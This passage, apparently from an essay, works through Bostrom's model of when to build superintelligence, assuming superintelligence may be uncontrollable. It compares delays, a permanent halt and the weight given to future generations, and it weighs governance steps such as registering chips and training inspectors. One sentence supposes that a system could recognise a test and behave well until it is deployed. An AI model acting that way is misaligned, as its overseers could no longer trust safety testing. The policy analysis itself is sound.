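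Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations and does not by itself support any policy. In the forum discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that its moral view is correct, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. One critic replied that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments in practice spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the far future.

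That fairly describes most government spending, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to extinction. Governments also plan decades or centuries ahead for nuclear waste and climate change. Carlsmith calls leaving future people out of such a decision "a morally glaring omission."

Counting future generations makes a large difference to the timing. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its level each year, Bostrom's best delay is about nine years. If the aim is instead for humanity to survive, and a safe superintelligence would remove Carlsmith's 0.1% yearly risk from other causes, the same method gives a delay of about 38 years, by which time the risk from superintelligence would be about 1%. Counting future generations therefore makes a long delay more attractive if research can succeed. If it can't, counting them means that even a ten-year delay saves only a tiny part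 of what a full halt would have saved.

### Why the strict claim makes delay cheap

Bostrom's argument against waiting assumes that superintelligence might go well, so that people who die before it arrives lose a chance of another 1,400 years. If the strict claim is true, they never had that chance, and the second part of his formula is zero however long anyone waits. The surgery in his comparison would then always kill the patient, so nobody would lose a cure by postponing it.

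The remaining value is the time people live before superintelligence arrives, which increases with every year of delay. With Bostrom's death rate, a ten-year delay is worth about nine years of life to the average person, and never building superintelligence is worth 40. The delay therefore keeps about 22% of the value of a full halt, close to the quarter in the simpler model. Bostrom mentions a "corner case" in which the risk is extremely high and research makes almost no progress, so nobody should ever build superintelligence.

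In Bostrom's model, old and sick people have the most reason to want superintelligence soon, because they may not survive a delay. Under the strict claim, superintelligence can only shorten their lives, so they gain from waiting, and a delay of a few years may cover all the time they have left.

But waiting has no downside only for someone who is nearly certain of the strict claim. Suppose a person is 90% confident in it and thinks superintelligence would be perfectly safe if it is false. Building then offers a 10% chance of 1,400 years of life, or 140 years on average, against 40 without superintelligence. Someone who counts only existing people and doesn't discount the future could therefore find uncontrollability very likely and still want to build. This is a serious argument against a ban, but it fails if future generations matter much, because building also has a 90% chance of ending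 human history. A discount rate of 3% is also enough to reverse the conclusion.

Even under the strict claim, a slowdown can do harm if it holds back weaker AI. Specialized systems might find new treatments without becoming superintelligent, and a limit on all AI research would delay those treatments. Bostrom points out that they would also make waiting easier. He estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would lose no more lives than a delay of less than ten years would now. A slowdown that leaves medical AI alone therefore avoids delaying treatments and reduces the harm of waiting.

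### Can a slowdown lead to a halt?

A slowdown might also be worth more than the years it adds because governments could use those years to prepare a full halt. Under the strict claim, raising the chance of a permanent halt by one percentage point would be worth ten expected years, as much as a ten-year delay itself. If the best ban governments could achieve had a 1% chance of failing each year, the slowdown would have to raise the chance of getting that ban by 11 percentage points for the increase to be worth the same ten years.

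Carlsmith supports "building the brakes," meaning preparing ways to restrain AI in case the evidence for restraint gets stronger. He expects political will to change as AI starts to transform the world. MIRI's staged plan also depends on growing concern. A slowdown gives both plans more time before anyone can build a superintelligence.

A slowdown could also give people evidence about whether control is possible. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers keep testing a system, and its chance of failing each test equals its true risk. If the strict claim is true, the system would fail every test. Suppose the government starts with even odds on the strict claim, and a controllable system would fail half its tests. After five failures in a row, the government should be about 97% confident that control is impossible. If it were willing to act on the results, the slowdown would become an unplanned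 halt.

Real tests are less reliable than this. A system that recognized a test could behave well until it was deployed, so a few passes would be weak evidence that it was safe. Companies might also treat every failure as a problem the next version will solve, since they would have strong commercial reasons to do so.

Temporary restrictions sometimes become permanent because people keep postponing their end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another moment. Healthy, comfortable leaders might likewise prefer to wait a little longer each time the date for superintelligence approached. Bostrom lists this among the dangers of a pause because it could deprive people of everything superintelligence might offer. But if superintelligence is uncontrollable, permanent delay is the best possible outcome. Bostrom expects competition to prevent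 such a delay unless a single developer or an international body controls the timing, so it depends on the same kind of enforcement as a ban.

A slowdown could also make a later halt less likely. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If campaigners predict a catastrophe that doesn't happen, governments may stop listening to them. An exemption for national security could move the research into military projects, which would be harder for outsiders to inspect. Cappelen and colleagues worry that safety measures lead to a larger eventual disaster, but that adds little here, since no later disaster could be worse than extinction.

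As MIRI's draft treaty warns, waiting would make a halt harder to enforce because chips would spread and more governments might build secret facilities. A halt is also easier to correct than a slowdown, because governments can lift a halt early if researchers make good progress, but they can't extend a slowdown after somebody has built a superintelligence.

Whether a slowdown helps therefore depends on its design. Suppose governments required companies to wait 90 days between models but let them keep buying chips and publishing better methods. After several years, a ban would be harder to enforce than today. If governments instead spent those years registering chips, training inspectors and protecting whistleblowers, a ban would become easier to enforce. Someone who believes the strict claim has reason to prefer the second policy even if it delays superintelligence by less.
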